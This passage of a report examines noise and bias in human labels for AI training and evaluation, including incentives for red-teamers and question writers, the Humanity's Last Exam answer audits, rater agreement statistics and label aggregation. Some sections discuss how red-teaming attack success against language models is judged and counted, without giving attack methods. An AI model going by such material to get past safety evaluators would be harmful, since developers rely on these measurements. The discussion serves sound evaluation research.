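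A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time, and exchanging arguments raises this to 85%. A majority vote of three workers who have exchanged arguments is then right 93.9% of the time, while a majority vote of five who have not is right 94.2% of the time. If arguing makes a label two-thirds more expensive, the two methods cost the same and the plain labels are slightly more accurate. If arguing added only the 7% extra time that experienced workers needed to copy an excerpt, the same improvement would be well worth having.

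This calculation assumes that workers make independent mistakes. If most of them misread the same guideline, collecting five labels would repeat the error, but a good argument might correct it.

Cicero (Chen and others, 2019) trains workers to argue well, then lets them discuss an item in real time. It also produces accurate labels, but discussion is too expensive for some tasks. In a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and others (a different Chang from the one behind the forecasting tournament), workers explained their answers where they disagreed and then reviewed each other's explanations. The explanations alone did not improve accuracy.

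That last result seems to conflict with the rationale study. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that the form of the reason matters, because free text is harder to check than an excerpt. The tasks also differed. A careless worker can miss a lot on a long web page, and asking her for an excerpt makes her look, but a single image may contain little to search for.

Discussion also makes consistency harder to measure. Two workers who have discussed an item will agree on it more often afterwards, but one may have deferred to the other's confidence. A fair test would then have them judge new items separately, to see whether they now apply the same standard.

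### Raters who consult a chatbot

A rater who works at home can paste the item into a chatbot and copy its answer. If many raters do this, the labels will make their judgment look more consistent than it is. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that researchers usually take consistent agreement as a sign that raters understand the guidelines in the same way. Agreement is not evidence of this if the raters copied their labels from the same chatbot.

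In *Closing the Loop* (2023), researchers asked annotators to find sponsored content among social media posts and showed some of them explanations written by ChatGPT. Those who saw the explanations agreed with each other more on every measure, and agreement rose even among the least reliable annotators. The explanations may have improved the labels by drawing attention to real signs of advertising, but agreement would also have risen if annotators had repeated the same ChatGPT mistakes.

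The effect can be substantial even if raters use the chatbot only some of the time. If two raters and a chatbot are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors, the raters agree 68% of the time without help. If each then copies the chatbot on a random half of the items, both will have copied it on a quarter of them, where they always agree. Overall agreement rises to

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.68 = 0.76$$

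and accuracy stays at 80%. With the two labels equally common, kappa goes from 0.36 to 0.52. Repeated items are no protection, because a chatbot that gives the same answer next month will make the rater look self-consistent too.

AI help could also make raters disagree more if some trust it more than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people used AI suggestions to extract greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers randomly varied the task, the incentives and the quality of the suggestions. They report that participants' success was more closely related to their attitudes to AI than to their demographic characteristics. When a suggestion is wrong, a trusting rater may accept it while a sceptical one corrects it, and the two would then disagree in the same way on every similar item.

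Both outcome and process accountability give raters a reason to consult a chatbot. Raters whose pay depends on gold questions will use one if it answers those questions well, and raters whose rationales are graded can have it write them. Kutlu and colleagues argued in 2020 that faking a rationale would take as much effort as honest work, but workers then had to search the page for a passage themselves. A chatbot can now find a suitable passage for whichever answer a worker picks, so a company that repeated the rationale experiments today might get well-supported labels from people who had not read the page.

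## Red-teamers and question writers paid when a model fails

A red-teamer who both finds a model's failures and judges whether they are real has a financial reason to count doubtful cases when paid per success. Question writers also do both jobs, because the model "fails" whenever its answer differs from theirs. The writer's answer is therefore a label, and if it is wrong, a correct answer from the model counts as a failure.

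Nobody appears to have randomly assigned red-teamers to be paid per success or by the hour and then compared their labels. The evidence is indirect, and the best of it comes from audits of test questions.

### A lower bar for success

Suppose two red-teamers judge the same 100 attempts, whose harmfulness is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The guidelines count anything above 7 as a success. If they are paid by the hour, both red-teamers follow the guidelines, so each reports 30 successes and they agree on every attempt.

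Now suppose the company pays each of them for every success she reports. One starts counting anything above 6 and the other anything above 3, so they report 40 and 70 successes. They disagree on 30 attempts, and kappa falls from 1 to 0.44. Neither has to be dishonest, since a borderline output can be read either way. But someone who needs the money more, or doubts that anyone will check, will probably lower her threshold further.

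Each of them would give the same labels again next week, so repeating items would not reveal the problem. Comparing their labels might not reveal it either, because if both lowered the threshold to 4, they would again agree on everything but mislabel 30 attempts.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score 1,040 model outputs for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. A red-teamer paid per success would earn about three and a half times as much under the lower threshold.

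### How selection concentrates wrong answers

Question writers face a further problem, which arises even if the reward doesn't change their behaviour. Suppose they submit 1,000 questions and 5% of these have a wrong answer in the key. A model solves 80% of the sound questions, and the organisers accept only the questions it "fails". They accept all 50 questions with a wrong key, because the model's answer never matches it, and 190 of the 950 sound ones. The share of accepted questions with a wrong key is then

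$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)(1-s)} = \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.20} \approx 21\%$$

where $w$ is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and $s$ is the share of sound questions that the model solves. The better the model, the worse the result.

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions accepted | Questions with a wrong key accepted | Share of accepted questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
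| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

The calculation assumes that nobody checks the answers, that the model never makes the same mistake as the writer, and that writers submit the same questions whatever the reward. If the model shared the writer's mistake on a fifth of the questions with a wrong key, the 21% would fall to 17%. If instead the reward made writers careless and 10% of their keys were wrong, the 21% would rise to 36%.

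The same numbers give how confident a writer should be in her own answer. If she is normally right 95% of the time, and a model that solves 80% of sound questions disagrees with her, she should be only 79% confident. If the model solves 95%, she is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A careful writer would therefore recheck her answer when the model disagrees, which is also when the question becomes worth money to her.

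Paying per failure discourages that check. With the 80% model, a question with a wrong key is five times as likely to earn a payment as a sound one, and with the 95% model it is twenty times as likely. Even a writer who never works out these odds will notice which of her questions earn a payment.

The essay in Reboot describes a friend of the author, a mathematics student in Britain, who wrote problems for Outlier at an advertised $50 an hour. If the model solved a problem quickly, the platform considered it too easy and paid him nothing, so he could work for an hour and earn no money. He told the author that he enjoyed looking for questions that would "beat" the model. Other mathematicians had to approve every question and its answer, which should have caught some mistakes. The essay shows that a platform has used this pay rule with a separate check, but it is a secondhand account of one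 person's experience and gives no count of wrong answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 public questions, most at graduate level or beyond. Its organisers were the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which owns Outlier. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions supplied the questions, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question.

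A question could earn money only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. Every model in the check had to fail a question with an exact answer, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question. These failures did not guarantee payment, because the organisers chose the prizewinners themselves.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 defeated the models and went to human reviewers. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then to the public questions and a private set.

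If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, and the models were marked wrong on all of them, then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 27%, had a wrong key. The true figure is uncertain, partly because some attempts were probably reworded versions of the same question. A writer who rewords a question until the models get it wrong will stop when she has made it hard enough, but also when she has accidentally introduced a mistake.

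Human review was supposed to remove such mistakes. One to three people with graduate degrees reviewed each question in the first round, and organisers and selected reviewers approved the final set. However, first-round reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question meant to be difficult for specialists.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly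 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

Ríos blames the rule that questions had to defeat the models. The numbers fit that explanation. If 29% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers had a wrong key, that would be about 3,800 questions, or 5% of all attempts. An ordinary rate of slips is therefore enough to produce the audit's result, without any need to assume that prizes made people dishonest. (Reviewers presumably removed some wrong keys, so the original rate may have been higher.)

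The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. They had audited two samples of 300 questions before release, and removed or revised similar problems after the first. In the second sample, experts disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of questions. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one reviewer's disagreement had been enough to count a question as disputed, a rule the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method.

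Their defence of using several reviewers is reasonable. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of information essential for confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper. They also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not cover, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

The audits before release also let the question writers answer objections. The writers know the subject well, but their co-authorship, and sometimes a prize, depended on the question. FutureHouse had an interest too, since its audit displayed its own search agent. Even the organisers' lower figure for disputed answers is high for an exam whose questions were each supposed to have one clear answer.

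A larger check came from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, who work at Alibaba, a developer of AI models. They went through all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and their own specialists, and put each into one of three groups:

- 668 questions that they accepted without changes
- 1,143 that they revised
- 689 whose validity they could not settle

The second group includes questions where only the written solution needed work, so it is not a count of wrong answers. On questions where they corrected the problem or the answer, models then scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher. Scores on the whole exam rose by 7 to 10 points on average. For most models, this rise was about 26% of the rise on the corrected questions. If scores on all other questions stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the exam's questions had a corrected problem or answer, though some of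 these corrections only fixed notation.

The higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem because Zhai and colleagues used strong disagreement between models and the official answer as one sign of a faulty question. Correcting those questions will naturally raise the models' scores. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

The results also allow a rough check on the selection calculation, which assumes that a model never matches a faulty key. Before the corrections, models matched the official answer on 8 to 20% of these questions, so the assumption is too strict, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

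The audits can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effects of selection and difficulty. Doing so would require a second group of experts who wrote equally difficult questions but were paid by the hour, whether or not a model could solve them.

### Agreement on whether an attempt succeeded

The available evidence on red-teaming is about how well graders agree when nobody pays them for successes. The best-known early figures come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. In it, 324 crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to get models to behave badly and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated a random sample of 1,000 attempts.

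| Raters | Scale | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the attempt and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| The same four | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| The three reviewers only | Success or not | 0.55 |

Raters agreed more when the person who made the attempt was excluded. Half of the pairs among the four raters include that person, so if all four called a similar share of attempts successful, agreement between attackers and reviewers must have been around 0.43. People therefore seem to judge their own attempts somewhat differently even without a financial reason. Kappa doesn't show whether they were more lenient or stricter, and the reviewers may also have learned to think alike, since they shared a chat channel.

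Most of the crowd workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whatever the result, so the study doesn't test the effect of paying per success.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that one annotator who regraded 124 model responses after an interval gave 93% of them the same label as before, a kappa of 0.80. If other graders are similarly consistent, most of their disagreement with one another comes from lasting differences in how strictly they grade. One person is weak evidence for this, though, and the material differed from that in the 2022 study.

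Many recent red-teaming studies don't specify what counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on a program, called an automated evaluator, to label outputs as harmful or not. Thirteen of the 76 used human annotators.

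They then compared eight of these evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs. All eight agreed on 928, but successes were rare, so most of that agreement was about harmless outputs, much as in the earlier example of kappa and rare labels. One of the researchers had labelled every output by hand and counted 48 successes, and the evaluators disagreed with one another on 39 of them.

The evaluators' disagreement could change a study's conclusion. Half of the outputs came from each of two AI models, and the human labels showed little difference between them. One evaluator found the first model easier to attack and another found the second easier, but only the latter difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some disagreements were errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. Others came from different definitions of success, because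 one evaluator may check whether the model did what was requested and another whether the output could cause harm.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains why using the same judge for every model doesn't solve this. In its example, two systems are equally easy to attack, but their measured average success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The argument applies equally to human graders.

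The hand labels by Wan and colleagues came from one person, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also relied on one annotator, so neither study can be used to measure how well people agree. The main evidence here on agreement between human graders is therefore the 2022 figures, which cover models that are now very old.

### Checks before payment

A company can still pay people for finding model failures if someone else confirms the failures first. For *Adversarial NLI*, a 2020 dataset of sentence pairs, Nie and colleagues had writers try to produce examples that a model would get wrong. Other people then checked the examples where the model's label differed from the writer's, to confirm that the writer's was right.

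Under the selection formula, if a model solves 80% of the sound questions, checkers must catch 80% of the wrong keys to bring their share among accepted questions back to the original 5%, leaving ten questions with a wrong key and 190 sound ones. Both kinds of question are then equally likely to earn money, since one in five of each gets through. If the model solves 95% of the sound questions, checkers must catch 95% of the wrong keys. Checking therefore has to improve as models do, but a five-minute limit weakens it for the questions that most need attention.

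The checker should ideally work out an answer before seeing the writer's, because a plausible solution is easier to accept than to produce. But one checker is not enough to decide a writer's pay. In the review of HLE's biology, chemistry and health questions, the disputed share fell from 25% to 18% when a question needed more than one objection to count as disputed. If the larger group of reviewers was right, relying on one reviewer's verdict would have left writers unpaid for many questions with correct answers.

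For red-teaming, the equivalent is a separate grader who earns the same whatever she decides and preferably doesn't know who made the attempt. The higher agreement among Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers is modest evidence for this, but the stronger argument is that a grader with nothing to gain has no reason to be lenient. She also needs to understand the subject. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowd workers knew enough to judge some technical answers, and the annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could check code more easily than a claim about an unfamiliar country's history.

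Written criteria leave less room for interpretation. Wan and colleagues gave their annotator criteria that varied with the type of request. For weapons or hacking, an output with steps counted as a success even if the steps would not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. Of the eight evaluators, an AI judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts by stated criteria agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. The judges' instructions also differed in other ways, so the criteria may not fully explain the closer agreement.

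In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of AI agents that use websites, people and an automated judge applied the same written conditions for success. The judge matched the people's agreed verdict on about 91% of runs. The people had settled their disagreements by discussion first, so this figure doesn't show how often they agreed independently. Written criteria may still help people too, especially when a payment depends on the verdict, because a red-teamer and a grader can argue about a rule instead of an impression.

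A company can also pay less for each success and pay for every well-documented attempt, including those that fail. Suppose a red-teamer makes 100 attempts and five succeed. At $100 per success, she earns $500, and getting one more borderline output counted as a success earns her another $100. At $4 per documented attempt and $20 per success, she also earns $500, but getting the borderline output counted adds only $20. Documenting failed attempts also lets the company calculate a success rate, which it can't do if red-teamers report only their successes.

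No experiment seems to have tested this mixture, which is a form of hybrid accountability. In the 2022 study, crowd workers earned the same for failed attempts as for successful ones, and some produced many nearly identical attempts with little thought. Requiring a red-teamer to record what she was testing, why she expected the model to fail and how it responded would probably make it harder to earn money that way, and would give the grader something to check besides the output.

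## Methods that make labels more consistent

The right remedy for inconsistent labels depends on the kind of noise in them. Clearer instructions can help raters who misunderstood the original ones, but tired raters need a break instead. A company that runs a noise audit first can avoid paying for the wrong remedy.

### Differences between raters

Written criteria are the usual first step when raters differ in severity or interpretation. The company defines each label, has a few raters try the definitions on a small batch, and adds an example wherever they disagreed. It then stops editing the text so everyone works from the same version.

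Good examples seem to help more than extra detail. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) examined how changes to scoring criteria affect agreement between people and AI raters. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), agreement tended to rise when representative examples and context were added and each criterion was scored in a separate request, and to fall as the criteria became more complex. We can only infer that these changes would affect agreement between two people in the same way.

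Criteria can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that clarifying the criteria made AI judges agree more with one another, but not more with humans. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) give a human example. Designers at UCLA focused on high agreement when they created a scheme for classifying television violence. They achieved it, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series. Kraus and Kroll advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, which is good advice for a label such as "offensive" but probably not for one such as "unsafe dose".

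Calibration sessions let raters compare how they apply the criteria. For *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, three annotators held four workshops. They independently labelled the same pilot conversations, discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. They then stopped changing the criteria and independently labelled 180 turns of conversation. The published agreement figures come from the labels for these 180 turns, before any further discussion.

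The benefit of such training is easy to overestimate. *DeliChess* (2026) reports that the mean kappa of 12 trainee annotators against a set of reference labels rose from 0.494 to 0.884. But they had seen the reference labels before revising their own, and the paper warns that the higher figure does not measure independent agreement. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a better design, in which seven annotators worked independently before and after a workshop and the researchers compared each of them with an expert standard. The second round should use new items, since raters may remember what the group decided about the old ones.

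Calibration takes everyone's time, and the company has to repeat it when new people join. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator's AC1 agreement with two returning colleagues was only 0.08 and 0.11.

Even well-trained raters may remain harsher or more lenient than their colleagues. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that professional translators' average scores stayed within 20% of the group mean for one pair of languages and within 30% for another. A company can correct for this afterwards by converting each score $x$ to a z-score:

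$$z = \frac{x-\text{the rater's average}}{\text{the standard deviation of her scores}}$$

Rescaling scores relative to each rater's average makes a harsh rater's 5 and a lenient rater's 8 count the same if each is that rater's average. This takes almost no effort, but a rater who happened to receive the worst answers will look harsh, and rescaling will wrongly raise her scores. It also does not reduce pattern or occasion noise. In the earlier audit of three raters, correcting their averages would have reduced the squared noise from 2.33 to 1.67.

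Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested rescaling ratings to z-scores, using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations. They simulated repeated evaluations and checked whether each design ranked the translation systems consistently. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains came in studies that had not followed their other recommendations. They strongly recommend having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input. A harsh rater then lowers all the systems' scores, so their ranking is less likely to change.

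Asking raters to compare outputs directly also makes their general harshness matter less. In one method from *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), a translation gets one penalty point if the rater considers it worse than the other translation and two if she considers it much worse. Raters may still differ over what "much worse" means.

When raters have seen different items, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate their severity and the quality of the items together. With the rater's severity written as $s_r$, the formula in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) is

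$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - s_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the item, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on the quality being judged, such as clarity, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of moving from score $c$ to the next one. If one rater is one unit more severe than another, her odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 37% of the other rater's. The model requires raters to overlap on enough items, directly or through other raters. Otherwise, a low average could come from a harsh rater or a poor set of answers.

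### Variation within one rater

Repeated items are mainly a way of finding inconsistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Without the reversal, someone who always prefers the response on the left would look perfectly consistent. The annotators also saw pairs of identical responses, which test whether people are reading at all.

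A company could also average two judgments from the same rater, but this reduces only occasion noise. By the earlier audit's estimates for the whole pool of raters, averaging two judgments from the same rater would reduce the total squared noise from 3.33 to 3.00, while averaging one judgment from each of two raters would reduce it to 1.67.

The evidence for limiting session length is less direct. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, as measured by Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance by assuming that every label is equally likely. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to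 between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

A change in the mix of tweets could explain some of that increase, which makes it weaker evidence of fatigue. If tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels appeared in random order, even a perfectly attentive person would give the same label about 1.6 times in a row on average.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found a stronger association with timing. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with university deadlines, when the students spread their work over more days. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working together and talking about it. The study is a good reason to check agreement batch by batch, but it doesn't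 show that everyone should label at the same time.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers stayed consistent throughout their time on a task, contrary to the research on fatigue that it reviews. Crowd workers can usually stop when they are tired, so limits on session length may matter more for raters on compulsory shifts. A company could test this by randomly assigning shorter sessions and placing repeated items at the beginning and end of each session. Shorter sessions slow the work and may lower earnings for raters paid by the hour.

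Splitting a judgment into separately scored parts gives a rater less to hold in mind at once and lets the company set how much each part counts. Suppose two raters both score an answer 9 for accuracy and 5 for tone. If one gives accuracy three-quarters of the weight and the other one-quarter, their overall scores are 8 and 6. If the company weights the parts equally, both overall scores are 7.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface for comparing two chatbot answers. The interface breaks each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers. The 160 online participants chose the more helpful answer in each pair. Their choices matched the reference preferences 4.7% more often than with ordinary text, and 6.4% more often when they were uncertain. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. The reference preferences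 came from other people's choices, so some of the gain could be conformity with popular opinion. The researchers also say the design is unsuitable for judging the tone, style or coherence of a whole text.

Splitting a judgment into separate scores doesn't always raise agreement, either. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, raters agreed most on holistic scores. Adding up separate scores can also produce a wrong label when the parts interact, as in the earlier example of an exact dose, so a rater still needs to judge the answer as a whole.

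### Averaging what remains

Suppose each of $n$ raters makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

The numerator on the left is the sum of the raters' variances and the covariances between them. Averaging five ratings reduces the variance to 20% of a single rating's if errors are independent, but only to 36% if the correlation between errors, $\rho$, is 0.2.

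| Ratings per item | Variance left if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 52% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 43% |

The variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many people the company hires. This limit can be serious. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine AI models used as judges, which made the panel worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on about 5% of the items.

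People also share errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by AI. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five such workers would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many workers found the same sentences difficult or made the same mistakes.

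Calibration can therefore reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose untrained raters' errors are independent and have a variance of 4. Calibration halves the variance to 2 but gives raters a shared way of judging, which raises the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, from 0 to 0.5. The variance of a five-rater average then rises from 0.8 to 1.2. A company that buys one or two labels per item should still calibrate its raters, but one that buys twenty should be more careful about making them judge alike.

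Collecting more ratings per item also leaves less money for rating other items. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 ratings to estimate a chatbot's average score. The quality of the chatbot's answers has a variance of 4, and so do the raters' independent errors. Rating 1,000 answers once each gives the estimated average a variance of 0.008, while rating 500 answers twice each gives it a variance of 0.012. Riley and colleagues likewise recommend one rating per item for ranking translation systems on a fixed budget, though they caution that other tasks may have different noise. A second rating may be more useful for training data or an answer key, where each label matters individually.

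### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A simple average or majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's reliability without using trusted answers.

Suppose five raters decide whether each of many chatbot outputs is harmful, and half of the outputs are. Raters A and B are right 90% of the time, and C, D and E are right 60% of the time, but the company doesn't know this. It can proceed as follows:

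1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for every output.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels. A and B match them about 85.6% of the time, and the other three about 68.1%.
3. Use these rates to calculate how likely each output is to be harmful.
4. Estimate the raters' accuracy again from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

If only A and B flag an output, the majority vote calls it harmless. At the third step, the probability that it is harmful is

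$$\frac{0.856^2 \times 0.319^3}{0.856^2 \times 0.319^3 + 0.144^2 \times 0.681^3} \approx 0.78$$

The method therefore overrides the majority in its first round. With enough outputs, the estimates approach the raters' true accuracy, and the probability rises to 96%.

The example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often they give each label to items in each true category. It can distinguish a rater who misses half of the harmful outputs from one who flags half of the harmless ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that the method does not account for the difficulty of an item. GLAD, a related method, does, but it describes each rater with a single measure of ability. Both methods need enough labels from each rater to estimate these quantities, so they are of little use for someone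 who has labelled a dozen items.

The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label. Suppose A and B work carefully, while C, D and E all paste the outputs into the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. C, D and E always agree, so they win every vote. At the second step they appear to be right 100% of the time, while A and B match the provisional labels only 58% of the time. The method then gives nearly all the weight to the chatbot's answers.

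*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a similar case with three AI judges, two of which share training data. Treating the judges as independent produces the wrong label, even though the calculation uses the correct accuracy for each judge. A company can look for this problem by checking whether some raters give the same wrong answers on gold questions. It should also keep the original labels, because someone with a consistent minority view on a question of values can look unreliable to this method too.

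### Discussion, adjudication and confidence

Raters should judge an item independently before they discuss it. Otherwise they may adopt a confident colleague's mistake, which makes their errors more correlated. The company can record the independent labels, let raters discuss the items they disagree on, and then record their revised labels separately.

The experiments on arguments between crowd workers had mixed results, and it is still an open question whether discussion helps in AI training. In its research agenda, AISI asks whether discussing preferences before rating improves alignment, and cites a 2018 study by Navajas and others as evidence that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy.

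Adjudication, in which another person settles disagreements, often deals with differences that hardly matter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed directly on 65.2% of 500 cases, and adjudication settled another 28.6%. Of the disagreements in cases that went to adjudication, 39.2% were between equivalent answers, 36.4% were clinically insignificant, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. Quickly screening out the trivial disagreements first could save a good deal of expensive expert time.

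A company that reviews only disagreements will miss mistakes that annotators share. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about anxiety, two of the researchers also reviewed posts on which the annotators had agreed. They changed 120 of those labels, or 23.5%. Of these changes, 96 involved a catch-all category, and 57 of those 96 involved a single rule about news reports, so a clearer instruction at the start might have prevented many of them. One researcher proposed each label and the other checked it, which could have biased the checker toward the proposed label.

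Adjudicators can also disagree with one another. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people look for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. They sent 834 passages to adjudicators, mostly because the first annotators had disagreed or had missed a possible error that GPT-5 found. In about 70% of the comparisons on these passages, a first annotator had seen no error where a medical expert found one. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary passages, since the researchers selected these for signs of an error.

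Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the passages and agreed on 81%, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. The experts judged almost 90% of the passages wrong, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cecil and Freedman sensibly treat an expert's verdict as further evidence rather than as the truth. They also found that GPT-5 missed errors that the human annotators caught, so it could not replace the first round.

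Raters could also state how sure they are, and the company could give confident answers more weight. Suppose two raters' independent errors have variances of 1 and 4. The simple average of their answers has an error variance of 1.25, which is higher than the better rater's alone. Giving the better rater 80% of the weight lowers the variance to 0.80. But if the worse rater is more confident and gets 80% of the weight, the variance rises to 2.60. Confidence weighting is therefore only worth using after gold questions show that a rater's confidence matches her accuracy. AISI lists confidence weighting as an open question for alignment.

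A study of AI confidence gives some indirect support. Jain and colleagues had an AI rater label the sentences it was fairly confident about and had people label the other 280 of 1,918. On those 280, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combining the two raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

### AI help for raters

Showing raters labels suggested by an AI can make them agree more with each other by making their labels more like the AI's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label themes in conversations about community life. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model. In the main dataset, the overlap between the human majority's labels and GPT-4's suggestions was 40% when annotators worked alone and 81 to 87% when they saw suggestions. Unanimous agreement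 among the five annotators on a suggested label rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.

The suggestions didn't save time, although annotators who received them also had to answer an extra question about how useful they were. These annotators reported more confidence in their work. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared in the labels for 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. An analyst could have drawn quite different conclusions about the community from the two sets of labels.

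Using assisted labels as an answer key also inflates the score of the model that supplied the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse on such a subjective task, but they can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4.

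Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on sentences their AI rater was unsure about. Showing people only search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped when the AI's verdict, which people did not see, was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

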